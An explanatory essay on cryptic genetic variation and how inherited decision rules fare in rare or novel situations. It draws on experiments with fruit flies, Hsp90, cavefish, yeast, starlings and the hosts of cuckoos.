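Some genetic differences have no effect on fitness in the conditions a species usually meets, so selection neither removes the worse variant nor spreads the better one. If conditions change, the same differences may matter a great deal. Biologists call such differences cryptic genetic variation. *cryptic genetic variation* (senecio7, 2010) summarises an early example from the geneticists Daniel Hartl and Daniel Dykhuizen, who studied strains of *E. coli* with different versions of an enzyme. The strains were equally fit when they fed on glucose, but not when they fed on a related compound, gluconate.

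Differences in decision rules could stay hidden in the same way. Two birds that make the same choices among familiar foods may have inherited different rules, and the difference would appear only when they found a food unlike any their ancestors ate.

### How development hides genetic differences

In the 1940s the biologist Conrad Waddington proposed that many genetic differences stay hidden because development corrects for them. An animal grows roughly normal organs despite small differences in temperature, diet or genes. He called this canalization.

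A backup gene can hide genetic differences. Suppose either of two genes can do a job alone. Some animals inherit a broken copy of the first gene, others a broken copy of the second, and all of them look the same. The faults appear only in animals that inherit both, or when new conditions require both genes to work. *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis* (2025) describes such groups of genes with overlapping functions as a likely place for hidden variants to build up.

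Selection can't distinguish between genes that produce the same trait, so only mutation and drift determine how much variation accumulates. In the standard model, where every mutation creates a new version of the gene, two randomly chosen copies differ with probability

4Neμ / (1 + 4Neμ),

where Ne is the effective population size and μ is the gene's mutation rate. If μ is 0.00001, this probability is 4% when Ne is 1,000 and 29% when Ne is 10,000. If stress then overwhelms the correcting mechanism, differences in many genes can take effect at once.

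Selection easily explains why development corrects for changes in the environment, since animals encounter them constantly. *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* (2016) points out that correction for mutations is harder to explain. Mild mutations end up harming a population as much as severe ones, so if a mechanism halves the harm each mutation does, mutations become twice as common and the mechanism's benefit eventually disappears.

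Hermisson, Hansen and Wagner (2003) found that stabilising selection does not generally canalize a trait, that is, make it less sensitive to mutations. In their models, selection mainly buffered the trait against mutations in the genes with the highest mutation rates, and this often made it more sensitive to mutations in other genes.

### Waddington's fruit flies

Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, tested the idea on fruit flies from a wild Edinburgh strain. In normal conditions, every fly had complete wing veins. When Waddington kept pupae at 40°C for four hours, about 34% of the adults had a gap in one small connecting vein or lacked it.

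Waddington then bred two lines, one only from flies with the damaged vein and the other only from flies with normal wings, and heated the pupae in every generation. After 23 generations, the heat damaged the vein in 97% of flies in the first line and 14% in the second. Some of the early rise in the first line came from heating pupae only at their most sensitive age, which Waddington began doing in the fifth generation. In the second line, the share with damaged veins fell to 7%, rose to 27% and then fell again, for reasons Waddington could not explain.

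From the 14th generation, a few flies in the first line had damaged veins without being heated. Waddington bred from such flies and produced four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies had damaged veins at an ordinary 25°C. A trait that had appeared only under stress now appeared without it, a change Waddington called genetic assimilation.

A threshold can explain this even if flies don't inherit the effects of the heat. Suppose a vein fails when a fly scores at least ten points, each of many gene variants adds one point, and heat adds six. If flies in the original strain have up to six of these variants, none reaches ten in normal conditions, but heat makes the vein fail in flies with four or more. Breeding from those flies combines their variants, until some offspring have ten and the vein fails without heat.

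Waddington's crosses showed that variants on several chromosomes contributed to the trait. The response to selection also began immediately, which suggests that the variants were already present. New mutations would have had to arise in many genes and in many flies at once to change such large populations so quickly.

Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, repeated the experiment with a different trait, extra wing veins, and sequenced the flies' DNA. In a population bred from four inbred strains, extra veins persisted without heat from the eighth generation on. Variants in many genes changed in frequency, and the researchers attribute the result to variants present at the start. When they tested the four strains separately, one assimilated the trait, one never did, and two died out after three generations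 of heat.

Extra veins also became common when the researchers selected flies for the trait without ever heating them. Some of the variation must therefore have been visible without heat, so selection could act on it. According to Genes to Genomes, a blog about genetics research, Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues found that new mutations can also drive assimilation, so existing variants don't explain every case.

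### A protein that seemed to hide mutations

In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist proposed that a protein called Hsp90 hides genetic differences. Proteins must fold into the right shape to work, and Hsp90 helps fold many of the proteins that carry signals during development. Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla (2007), in *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution*, explain how stress could interfere with this. Heat and other stresses damage proteins throughout the cell. Hsp90 binds to the damaged proteins, which leaves less of it for the signalling proteins, so weaknesses elsewhere in the same pathways begin to affect development.

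Rutherford and Lindquist studied fruit flies with one defective copy of the Hsp90 gene and flies raised with a drug that impairs the protein. Abnormalities appeared in almost every part of the adult body. The type of abnormality depended on the strain, and abnormal flies tended to have offspring with similar defects. One selection experiment began with a single male with deformed eyes and three or four normal females. The deformity became common over several generations and persisted when Hsp90 worked normally again.

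*Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90* (2006) estimated how strongly seven traits could respond to selection in flies with defective Hsp90. For two traits, the expected response was 1.5 to 2 times as large as in normal flies. For the numbers of certain bristles, which hardly vary in normal flies, it was up to 14 times as large.

Losing Hsp90 can also cause mutations by letting some stretches of DNA move around the genome. However, *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* (2012) argues that this takes a much larger loss than the roughly 50% reduction that exposes hidden variation. New mutations are therefore unlikely to explain most of Rutherford and Lindquist's results.

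### Eye size in cavefish

The Mexican fish *Astyanax mexicanus* has eyes in rivers but lost them in caves. Rohner, Jarosz and colleagues (2013), in *Cryptic Variation in Morphological Evolution*, investigated whether hidden variation could have contributed to this loss. They raised fish with and without a drug that blocks Hsp90 and compared the spread of eye sizes in the two groups. They also raised river fish in water as low in dissolved salts as they had measured in one of the caves. This increased Hsp90 levels and triggered a similar stress response.

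| Fish | Treatment | Change in standard deviation of eye size | Change in standard deviation of eye-socket size |
|---|---|---|---|
| River fish | Drug | +83% | +108% |
| River–cave hybrids | Drug | +58% | Not given |
| River fish | Cave-like water | +50% | +58% |
| Cavefish | Drug | No visible eyes | −12%, not significant |

An 83% increase in the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, more than triples the variance. Some treated river fish had larger eyes than any untreated fish, and others had smaller eyes than any untreated fish. The drug did not change the eyes of an inbred zebrafish strain, so the changes in the river fish were probably not simply damage from the drug.

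Rohner and colleagues then bred treated river fish whose eyes were smaller than those of any untreated fish. The offspring grew up without the drug, but many also had smaller eyes than any untreated river fish, so at least some of the differences that the drug exposed were heritable.

The cavefish results also fit a history of selection for small eyes. The drug made their eye sockets smaller on average but no more variable, as if selection had already removed the variants that enlarge them. The evidence is weakest for the cave-like water, which increased the variation in eye size, because Rohner and colleagues did not breed from those fish to test how much of the increase was heritable. The drug exposed no hidden variation in body size or in the number of sense organs that detect water movement, so unfamiliar conditions don't release variation in every trait.

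### Hidden variation without a buffer

In 2004 Joachim Hermisson and Günter Wagner showed that hidden variation can build up without a mechanism that evolved to hide mutations, even though the results of these experiments seem to require one. The effect of a gene variant only has to depend on the environment or on other genes. Selection keeps variants rare if they have large effects in the usual environment, while variants with small effects there become more common. If a new environment changes which variants have large effects, some of the common ones will be among them.

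The formulas for mutation–selection balance and for traits with an intermediate optimum show how large the increase can be. Suppose that each individual has one copy of each gene and that a variant moves a trait a units from its optimum. The variant lowers fitness by k × a², so its share of the population settles at μ/(k × a²). Its contribution to the variance of the trait is roughly this share multiplied by a², or

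μ/k.

The size of the effect has cancelled out, because variants with larger effects are correspondingly rarer. If the same variant moves the trait b units in a new environment, its contribution there becomes

(μ/k) × (b²/a²).

The table shows two variants whose effects swap when the environment changes. We assume that μ is 0.00001 and that a deviation of one unit lowers fitness by 10%.

| Variant | Effect in usual environment | Share with variant | Variance in usual environment | Effect in new environment | Variance in new environment |
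|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 unit | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.1 units | 0.000001 |
| B | 0.1 units | 1% | 0.0001 | 1 unit | 0.01 |

The total variance rises about fiftyfold, even though the new environment doesn't make mutations or genes more powerful overall. Selection let variant B become a hundred times as common as variant A because B mattered little in the usual environment, although nothing there buffered it. If the two variants' effects had started out equal, swapping them would have changed nothing. The increase is smaller when the new environment resembles the old one, because most variants then keep roughly the same effects.

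Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016) note in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* that hidden variation can appear even when a change makes a trait more resistant to new mutations. A rise in variation therefore does not prove that a buffer has failed, which weakens the case for a buffer.

### Testing Hsp90 on new mutations

Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues reasoned that if Hsp90 hides the effects of mutations generally, it should hide the effects of new mutations as well as of mutations that have survived selection. They tested this in 94 lines of yeast descended from a single ancestor. Earlier researchers had repeatedly restarted each line from one randomly chosen colony over about 2,000 generations, so selection had little chance to remove mutations. The lines had gained an average of about four single-letter mutations each, along with others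 in repetitive DNA.

The researchers then photographed cells with and without a drug that blocks Hsp90 and combined 132 measurements of their shape into 29 traits. If Hsp90 hid the mutations' effects, the drug should have made the lines differ more. Instead, differences between lines shrank significantly in seven traits and grew significantly in none.

By contrast, the drug tended to increase the differences between strains in four collections of yeast from natural environments and breweries. Natural selection had already acted on the mutations in these strains. The researchers also tested 78 offspring of a cross between two natural strains, because selection had never acted on their new combinations of genes. The drug tended to make these offspring more alike, as it had with the strains carrying new mutations.

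Hsp90 therefore seems to alter the effects of many mutations without consistently reducing them. Selection removes mutations that change a cell's shape while Hsp90 is working, but leaves those that change it only when Hsp90 fails. An experimenter who blocks Hsp90 in natural strains finds mostly mutations whose effects Hsp90 had hidden, and may conclude that Hsp90 was protecting the cells from mutations.

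Yeast cell shape is a narrow test, and Hsp90 may still hide new mutations in other traits or species. But *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness* (2013) reports a similar experiment on another yeast protein, which also did not make cells more resistant to new mutations. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues accept that hidden variation is common in nature and may help species adapt, but they dispute why it exists. Their explanation is also more useful for decision rules, because it doesn't require the brain to have a special mechanism for hiding mutations.

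### Mostly harmful, occasionally useful

Selection has not acted on hidden variants in the conditions that reveal them, so most of their effects are probably harmful. Yeyati, Bancewicz and colleagues (2007), in *Hsp90 Selectively Modulates Phenotype in Vertebrate Development*, gave zebrafish a dose of an Hsp90-blocking drug too low to affect normal strains. In one strain, the drug exposed severe eye malformations the researchers had not seen before. It also worsened the effects of one known eye mutation and reduced those of another.

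Natural variation in Hsp90 can have similar effects. Chen and Wagner (2012), in *Hsp90 is important for fecundity, longevity, and buffering of cryptic deleterious variation*, examined more than 4,500 fruit flies from wild populations and studied natural mutations in the Hsp90 gene. Inbreeding lowered fitness more in lines with little Hsp90, as expected if normal levels hide some of the harm from existing variants.

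The geneticist Greg Gibson applied the same reasoning to human disease in 2009. Modern diets and living conditions may take people outside the range that human physiology evolved to handle, and Gibson suggested that variants that did little harm before now contribute to diseases such as diabetes and asthma. The recent rise in type 1 diabetes, which Mayo and Leach discussed, is compatible with this, but a new environment could also have caused it by raising everybody's risk by the same amount. Gibson's explanation requires genetic differences between people to matter more in modern conditions, and a rise in the overall rate of disease can't show that they do.

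Other released traits do no detectable harm. *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change* (Carey, Gorman and Rutherford, 2006) compared six related lines of flies after selection for or against deformed eyes. The deformity was up to 120 times as common in some lines as in others, but the researchers found no corresponding difference in survival, lifespan or success in competition.

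A few of the hidden variants released in new environments are beneficial. *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* (Sayed, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) reports one in the red flour beetle. When the researchers reduced Hsp90 in one generation, some descendants had eyes with about 75% fewer facets than normal. Small eyes appeared in 4–5% of descendants in the first experiments and in under 1% in two repeats. The trait persisted after Hsp90 levels returned to normal, and the researchers traced it to a single gene, *atonal*.

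Under constant light, small-eyed pairs averaged 24.3 offspring, compared with 18.3 for pairs of their normal-eyed siblings. With normal days and nights, the averages were 21.0 and 20.4, not a significant difference. The variant was close to neutral in ordinary light and clearly useful in conditions that the beetles rarely meet. But other abnormalities in the same experiment, such as deformed legs, were not heritable, and Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of traits that appear when animals lose Hsp90 are harmful.

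Laboratory evolution provides stronger evidence that hidden variation can speed up adaptation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (2026) describes an experiment with bacteria that produce a yellow fluorescent protein, which matches work that Jia Zheng and colleagues published in 2019. The researchers let the protein's gene accumulate mutations that did not affect how the protein worked, then selected for green fluorescence. Populations with this hidden variation evolved the new colour faster than populations without it. In 2011, Eric Hayden, Evandro Ferrada and Andreas Wagner had similarly found that populations of RNA enzymes with hidden variation adapted more quickly to a new target molecule.

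Hidden variation helps a population adapt because it lets the population spread across many sets of genes without losing fitness. Each set is a few mutations away from different new traits. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) found in a mathematical model that this spread speeds up adaptation only if an individual's possible mutations lead to some of the available traits but not all of them. If every individual can already reach every trait, spreading out provides no new ones, and resistance to mutation makes useful changes rarer.

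Faster adaptation benefits a population's descendants, but it doesn't help most of the animals that first meet the new conditions. Rutherford and colleagues give a similar reason why it would be hard for selection to favour a mechanism for releasing variation. A rare individual may gain from a new trait, but most gain nothing from random changes to their bodies.

### Larger differences in unfamiliar situations

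If selection has acted on genetic variants mainly through their effects in familiar situations, individuals should differ more from one another in unfamiliar situations. Relatives should also resemble one another, and differ from other families, more noticeably in those situations.

Researchers have to distinguish the amount of genetic variation from its share of all variation. Suppose that genetic and non-genetic differences each contribute one unit of variance in familiar conditions, so half the variation is heritable. If a new environment triples both, genetic variance rises from one unit to three, but the heritable share stays at half. Both can easily increase together, because stress also disrupts development at random. In *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90*, for example, flies with defective Hsp90 had more random variation as well as more genetic variation.

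*Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance* (2026) reports one of the most direct tests, using two species of *Senecio*, relatives of the daisy. Genetic differences in fitness increased when seeds grew in environments so unfamiliar that the plants could not adjust well enough to maintain their fitness. An earlier experiment found that genetic differences in flower production also increased when one of the species grew at an altitude of 2,000 metres, outside its usual range.

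The study suggests that some of the variants responsible may have no effect on fitness in the plants' native environments but strong effects elsewhere. It did not identify those variants, and it followed only the early part of the plants' lives. Genetic differences in how quickly plants developed in their native environments also predicted the increase, so the variation may have been visible there even though it made little difference to fitness.

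Populations do not always vary more in new environments. *Genetic and environmental factors affecting cryptic variations in gene regulatory networks* (2013) reports that they sometimes vary much more in new environments than in normal ones. But an environment can also be so harsh that every individual does badly, which leaves little variation in fitness. The theory predicts a large increase in variation only when the new environment changes which variants matter.

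Very little of this evidence concerns behaviour, and almost none concerns cognition. The flour beetles are probably the best case, because Sayed and colleagues found a heritable difference in a sense organ, identified its gene and measured its effect on reproduction in unusual conditions. Beetles with a quarter of the normal eye facets presumably see differently and may act differently, but the researchers did not test their choices. *Downregulation of the evolutionary capacitor Hsp90 is mediated by social cues* (2015) reports that signals from other beetles can lower Hsp90 levels in the same species. Social signals might therefore help release hidden variation, but this isn't evidence of hidden variation in behaviour.

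Learning makes the prediction harder to test on decisions. Animals that have practised a task often settle on the same successful choice, whatever rules they inherited. Differences in an unfamiliar task may be larger only because the animals have not yet learned it. A fair test would give related and unrelated animals equal practice at two tasks of similar difficulty, one their ancestors often faced and one they did not, and measure whether relatives resembled each other more in the second task than in the first.

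If hidden variation causes mistakes, different individuals should also make different ones. In the earlier example of a rule for a rare situation, mutation left one animal in ten with a faulty version and the rest with a working one. If every animal in a population makes the same mistake, differences between their genes can't explain it. Drift may have spread a faulty variant to all of them, or they may all be applying a rule that works well in other situations.

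## How rules selected for common situations govern rare ones

Animals inherit rules rather than a separate answer for every situation, and a rule produces some behaviour even in a situation none of their ancestors met. This is a serious objection to the argument from weak selection, because if selection in common situations maintains a rule, behaviour in rare situations need not decay. When behaviour in a rare situation does go wrong, it should go wrong in the same way in every animal with the rule.

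Suppose one rule governs two situations. Every individual meets the common one, where a wrong choice reduces fitness by 0.1%. One individual in 1,000 meets the rare one, where a wrong choice reduces fitness by 1%. A mutation that breaks the rule in both situations has a selection coefficient of

s = 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.00101,

about 100 times what the rare situation would contribute alone. If the same response suits both situations, selection on the common one also protects behaviour in the rare one.

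If the two situations look alike but need opposite responses, the response that suits the common one has a net advantage of 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.00099. Selection then maintains the mistake in the rare situation, and the mistake is more uniform across individuals in larger populations. A mistake that persists through drift should instead become less common as population size grows.

A variant that let animals tell the two situations apart would prevent the mistake, but its advantage would be only 0.00001, so drift and mutation could easily eliminate the variant. Weak selection therefore helps explain why the mistake persists, although the common situation determines what form it takes. The variant could also do harm. If it made just 1% of animals misread the common situation, the loss would cancel the whole gain.

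The same applies to decisions about amounts. Suppose the best amount is 0 in the common situation and D in the rare one, and fitness falls equally steeply around each. If an animal must use the same amount x in both, it loses least when

x = φD / (1 + φ),

where φ is the encounter rate for the rare situation. If φ is one in 1,000, the best compromise moves only 0.1% of the way towards the amount that suits the rare situation.

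A response selected for common situations works well in a rare one that resembles them, as it did for the simulated winter birds that used a neighbouring gene's fat target. It fails when a familiar cue means something different in the rare situation. In a lecture outline, the biologist Alex Kacelnik gives the example of brood parasitism, in which a bird raises another species' chick.

### Rules that selection couldn't tell apart

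Like hidden genetic variation, differences between rules may matter only in new conditions. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) points out that several rules may do well in the environment where they evolved, yet some may do very badly in a laboratory. It illustrates this with the debate over whether animals maximise their gains or follow the matching law.

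An animal follows the matching law if it divides its attempts between food sources in proportion to the food it gets from each. The same fraction of its attempts then succeeds at every source. Researchers have observed matching in pigeons, flies, mice, rats, monkeys and humans, although many animals choose the better source somewhat less often than the law predicts (Guo and Hermundstad, 2025, *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*).

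Matching is the best policy if food sources refill after an animal empties them. Suppose an animal tries a source p times per second, at random moments, and the source takes an average of T seconds to refill. The animal makes about pT fruitless attempts for each successful one, so the fraction that succeed is 1/(1 + pT), and it collects p/(1 + pT) items per second. The extra food from trying slightly more often is the derivative of that rate,

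1 / (1 + pT)²,

which is the square of the success fraction. To collect as much as possible, the animal should divide its attempts so that one more attempt would bring the same extra food at every source. This also makes the success fractions equal, so matching and maximising are the same behaviour. Selection in such an environment can't favour one rule over the other.

The rules lead to different choices if one source never runs out and pays off with a fixed probability, like a slot machine. Suppose an animal makes one attempt per second, choosing between a source that refills in 30 seconds on average and one that pays off on 4% of attempts.

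| Rule | Attempts at the refilling source | Success there | Total items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 80% | 4% | 144 |
| Maximising | 13% | 20% | 221 |

In 1979 Richard Herrnstein and Gene Heyman gave pigeons a choice of this kind. According to the abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, the pigeons earned about 60 fewer rewards per hour by matching than they would have by maximising.

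Matching can also result from trying to maximise. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* (2008) proves that a learner that tries to maximise its rewards ends up matching if it ignores how its past choices affect what it can expect now. In the example with refilling sources, an animal loses nothing by ignoring that effect.

It is less clear how much wild animals lose by matching. In simulations for *Matching provides efficient decisions*, Kubanek (2024) found that matching brought high or nearly optimal gains in a wide range of conditions. Guo and Hermundstad found that matching is often optimal when all sources refill in the same way, but can fall well short of optimal when they refill in different ways and at least one refills slowly.

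A rule that works well among competitors can also do poorly when an animal is tested alone. *Connecting behavioural biologists and psychologists* (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005) describes a rule in which a bee switches to another species of flower after finding a certain number of empty flowers in a row. When many bees compete, this rule spreads them across the flowers so that no bee could do better by behaving differently. But a bee that forages alone in an experiment may match its visits to the reward from each species when another policy would bring more nectar.

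### When the supposed mistake is the best choice

Houston and colleagues also consider that biologists may have misjudged what is best because they study decisions in settings that are too simple. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012) gives an example in which animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Only valley nests succeed in sunny weather, which occurs 75% of the time, and only plateau nests succeed when it rains.

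Each animal's offspring have the best chance of surviving if it nests in the valley, but a lineage that always nests there dies out the first time it rains. If a fraction f of the lineage nests in the valley, its long-run growth is proportional to

f^0.75 × (1 − f)^0.25,

which is highest when f is 0.75. The lineage does best by matching its choices to the weather, even though a quarter of its members appear to choose badly. This depends on the same weather affecting the whole lineage at once. If each nest had its own weather, always choosing the valley would be best.

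Preferences that run in a circle may have a similar explanation. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argue in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal can violate transitivity while maximising its gains. Fawcett and colleagues explain that the options available now often indicate which will be available later, so the best choice between two foods can depend on what their presence implies about future meals. In most laboratory tests the current options don't predict later ones, but the animal may respond as if they did.

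Fawcett and colleagues apply this reasoning to birds, insects and fish that prefer a food source they learned about while hungry, sometimes even to a more profitable one. In the wild, hunger is often a sign of poor conditions, when choosing the right food matters most. The researchers predict that such biases will be stronger in species that rely on patchy, short-lived foods such as fruit and nectar than in grazing animals. Testing this would require measuring both the biases and the natural environments of many species.

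### Starlings that gave up food for useless information

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found a much more serious mistake: starlings preferred a key that gave them less food. The birds chose between two keys to peck. One led to food 20% of the time, and it immediately turned one colour if food was coming and another if it wasn't. The other led to food 50% of the time, but its colours were unrelated to the outcome. With either key, the bird had to wait ten seconds for the outcome and couldn't use the information to change it.

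In the last three of ten sessions, the six birds in the analysis chose the informative key 99.9% of the time, losing 60% of the food they could have had. They kept choosing it when the researchers lowered its chance of food to 15% and then to 10%, at which point they were losing 80% of the available food. At 5%, they still chose it about three-quarters of the time on average. They switched to the other key only when the informative one never led to food.

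The birds understood what the colours meant. When they could choose between the colours directly, they picked the one that guaranteed food over the uncertain ones 83–89% of the time, and the one that ruled out food over the uncertain ones only 4–6% of the time.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the preference comes from a rule for hunting. A predator that sees its prey escape can stop chasing it and look for another. Let p be the chance of catching the prey, s the time spent searching for it and t the length of a full chase. Leaving out the time spent eating, a predator that finishes every chase catches

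p / (s + t)

prey per second. If it knows the outcome at the start and abandons hopeless chases, it catches

p / (s + pt).

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that animals ignore the search time when they compare options, because it is the same for both. The rate is then 1/t for the informative prey and p/t for the other, so the informative prey seems better however rarely the predator catches it. With a 10-second wait, the starlings would value the informative key at one meal every 10 seconds and the other key at one every 20.

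The researchers say that the preference would maximise the birds' gains if they could use the information. But this is true only if searching takes very little time. Let p₁ be the chance of food with the informative option and p₂ the chance with the other. Comparing the two full rates shows that the informative option is better only when

s < t × p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂ − p₁).

With the experiment's original probabilities, if the birds could have skipped the ten-second waits that could not end in food, the informative key would have given them more food per minute only when the gap between trials was under 3.3 seconds. The actual gap was 25 seconds, so even with skipping, that key would have given them about 48% less. The hunting explanation therefore requires the birds to ignore both the search time, represented by the gap between trials, and the hopeless waits, although only the hopeless waits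 are absent in the wild.

A second experiment supports the idea that the hopeless wait matters. When the informative colour appeared only after the ten-second delay, starlings almost always chose the better key, which had a 50% chance of food. To test whether birds liked the informative key because the colour that guaranteed food was a pleasant surprise, Vasconcelos and colleagues also removed that colour, leaving only the one that ruled out food. The birds preferred the better key at first but switched after a few sessions, eventually choosing the informative key 97.7% of the time.

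If wild starlings never have to wait for prey they know has escaped, the encounter rate φ is zero, and selection can't favour a rule that treats the wait as a loss. Nobody has measured how often such waits occur in nature. But pigeons make the same mistake in similar experiments, and monkeys sometimes give up part of a reward to learn the outcome early. Drift is unlikely to have produced such similar behaviour independently in each species, so a shared rule that is useful in other situations is a better explanation.

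### What lets evolution generalise

Whether an inherited rule works in new conditions depends on which patterns it captured in old ones. Machine learning systems can likewise overfit, meaning they perform well on their training examples by memorising peculiarities but fail on new examples. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues argue in *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) that evolution and learning follow the same principles, and that methods for preventing overfitting should have biological equivalents.

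Researchers simulated organisms whose genes regulated one another as the body developed. The insect-like bodies had four features, such as front wings and antennae, and each feature had two useful forms. Of the sixteen possible combinations, eight were the target bodies. The population evolved in three environments, each of which favoured one of the eight. The researchers then started development from random gene activity and recorded which bodies the evolved gene network tended to produce.

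| Generations between changes of environment | Bodies the network tended to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

The network did not produce all eight bodies at any rate of environmental change. When the environment changed every 20,000 generations, the network at first got better at producing both the three targets and the rest of the family. Later it kept improving on the targets but got worse at producing the rest.

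Overfitting happens because a small set of examples contains coincidences. Suppose every target with front wings also happens to have antennae. A network that links the two features can produce those targets reliably, but it will rarely produce a body with front wings and no antennae.

Kouvaris and colleagues then made each connection between genes slightly reduce fitness, which favoured networks with fewer connections. The population still evolved in only three environments, but its network now produced all eight bodies. Penalising strong connections helped less, and adding random variation to the targets only delayed overfitting. When each connection reduced fitness too much, the network captured nothing useful about its environments.

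Simple decision rules can also handle new cases well. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, discuss Take The Best, a rule that checks cues in order of reliability and decides by the first one that distinguishes the options. On the task of comparing German cities, which Bullock and Todd also used, it predicted new cases about as well as multiple regression or better. It also nearly always beat two more complex methods when there were few examples to learn from.

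But Kouvaris and colleagues' simulation made generalisation relatively easy, because every new target recombined familiar features that could vary independently. A simpler network would not help if an old cue took on a new meaning. The simulation also measured which bodies development could readily produce. That capacity helps a population adapt over generations, but it doesn't show that an individual would respond correctly to a rare situation.

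The simulations by Rago and colleagues are closer to individual decisions. Each organism responded to a cue according to the rule

response = a + b × cue,

where a and b were inherited. There were ten environments, and a single straight line gave the best response in all of them. When the environment changed every generation, the population evolved the correct line, even though responding to the cue carried a fitness cost. When it changed about every 4,000 generations, the population had time to evolve a fixed response to the current environment and then lose its sensitivity to the cue, so b averaged zero.

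A population with the correct line would also respond well to cues between the ten it had met, as long as the same relationship held, but badly in a rare environment that didn't fit the line. The slow adaptation that produces a good general rule therefore doesn't help the population evolve exceptions to it.

### What learning can correct

Animals can also correct an inherited rule during their lives. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which people judged which of two firms was more creditworthy and found out immediately whether they were right. When Take The Best was the better method, its use rose from under 30% to about 70% in roughly an hour.

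Learning by trial and error needs repetition, so it leaves mistakes in the same rare situations where selection is weak. Suppose an animal has to make a mistake five times before it stops. It avoids 99.5% of the mistakes it would otherwise make if it faces the decision 1,000 times, but only one mistake if it faces the decision six times. If animals meet a situation at random, on average once per thousand lifetimes, only about one animal in two million meets it more than once.

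Learning also weakens selection on the inherited rule. If an animal makes a mistake only five times before learning to avoid it, instead of 1,000 times, the mistake reduces its fitness much less, so a poor starting rule can persist. An animal that relies on experience to correct the rule may do badly if conditions change and feedback stops.

Even frequent decisions may provide too little feedback to learn from. A single error may be fatal, or its consequences may appear too late for the animal to connect them with the choice. An animal that always rejects a safe food never discovers that it is safe. Similarly, Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report that a procedure for learning the best order of cues could get stuck because it never tried good cues that started near the bottom of the list.

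Feedback doesn't guarantee improvement either. The starlings got either food or nothing after every choice, yet those that initially preferred the better key learned to prefer the worse one. They inherited their way of learning, which seems to have given no weight to the time they spent waiting when they knew no food was coming.

People can avoid some of these problems by learning from others. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer note that doctors who decide which patients to treat first rarely find out how their decisions turned out, so they mostly apply rules they learned in medical school. Such rules can correct rare mistakes if somebody has compared the outcomes of more cases than any individual doctor would see.

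## Brood parasites and the decision rules of their hosts

Birds that follow the rule "feed whatever begs in the nest" nearly always feed their own young. According to *The evolution of brood parasitism in birds* (Folk, 2025), about 1% of bird species exploit this rule by laying all their eggs in the nests of other species. Biologists call the species that do this brood parasites and call the birds that raise their chicks hosts. Brood parasites provide an unusually good test of whether selection corrects rare mistakes, because biologists can count how often hosts encounter them and observe what happens when the parasites arrive or disappear.

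A host of the common cuckoo usually loses its whole brood. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a female cuckoo removes one egg from the nest and lays her own, all in less than ten seconds. The cuckoo hatches before the host's eggs, and within hours the naked, blind chick pushes everything else out of the nest. The hosts feed it for about five weeks, even when it weighs six times as much as they do.

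Reed warblers judge how much food to bring by the open mouths they see and the begging calls they hear. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, but its rapid call sounds like several chicks. Its size alone does not explain how hard the hosts work. Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble put single blackbird or song thrush chicks, each as heavy as a cuckoo chick, in reed warbler nests, and the warblers brought them less food than they bring a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker by the nest played a cuckoo's begging calls, the warblers fed these chicks as much as they feed a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect.

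### When it pays to reject an egg

Many hosts throw out eggs that look wrong. But cuckoo eggs often resemble the host's, so a host that tries to reject them sometimes throws out its own. Whether rejection is worth the risk depends on the probability, p, that the nest contains a cuckoo egg.

Let B be the number of its own eggs that a rejecting host saves when there is a cuckoo egg, and C the number it loses by mistake when there isn't. Let K be the harm that raising a cuckoo does to the parents' later broods, also measured in eggs. Rejecting pays when

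p × (B + K) > (1 − p) × C,

so p must be higher than

C / (B + K + C).

In 1996 Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik estimated these quantities for reed warblers, leaving out K. A warbler lays four eggs, and a cuckoo replaces one of them.

| | Own eggs left if the warbler accepts every egg | Own eggs left if it tries to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Nest with a cuckoo egg | 0 | 1.75 |
| Nest without one | 4 | 3.64 |

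A warbler that tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time, and the cuckoo then destroys the brood. The other 70% of the time, the warbler removes the cuckoo egg but cracks an average of half an egg of its own, leaving 2.5 eggs. Across all attempts, it keeps an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. The researchers assumed that warblers make mistakes equally often when there is no cuckoo egg and lose 1.2 eggs per mistake, which leaves an average of 3.64 eggs.

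B is therefore 1.75 and C is 0.36, so the parents do better by rejecting when p is above 17%. The researchers got 19% because they rounded 3.64 to 3.6. If raising a cuckoo also reduced the parents' later broods by the equivalent of one egg, the threshold would fall to 12%.

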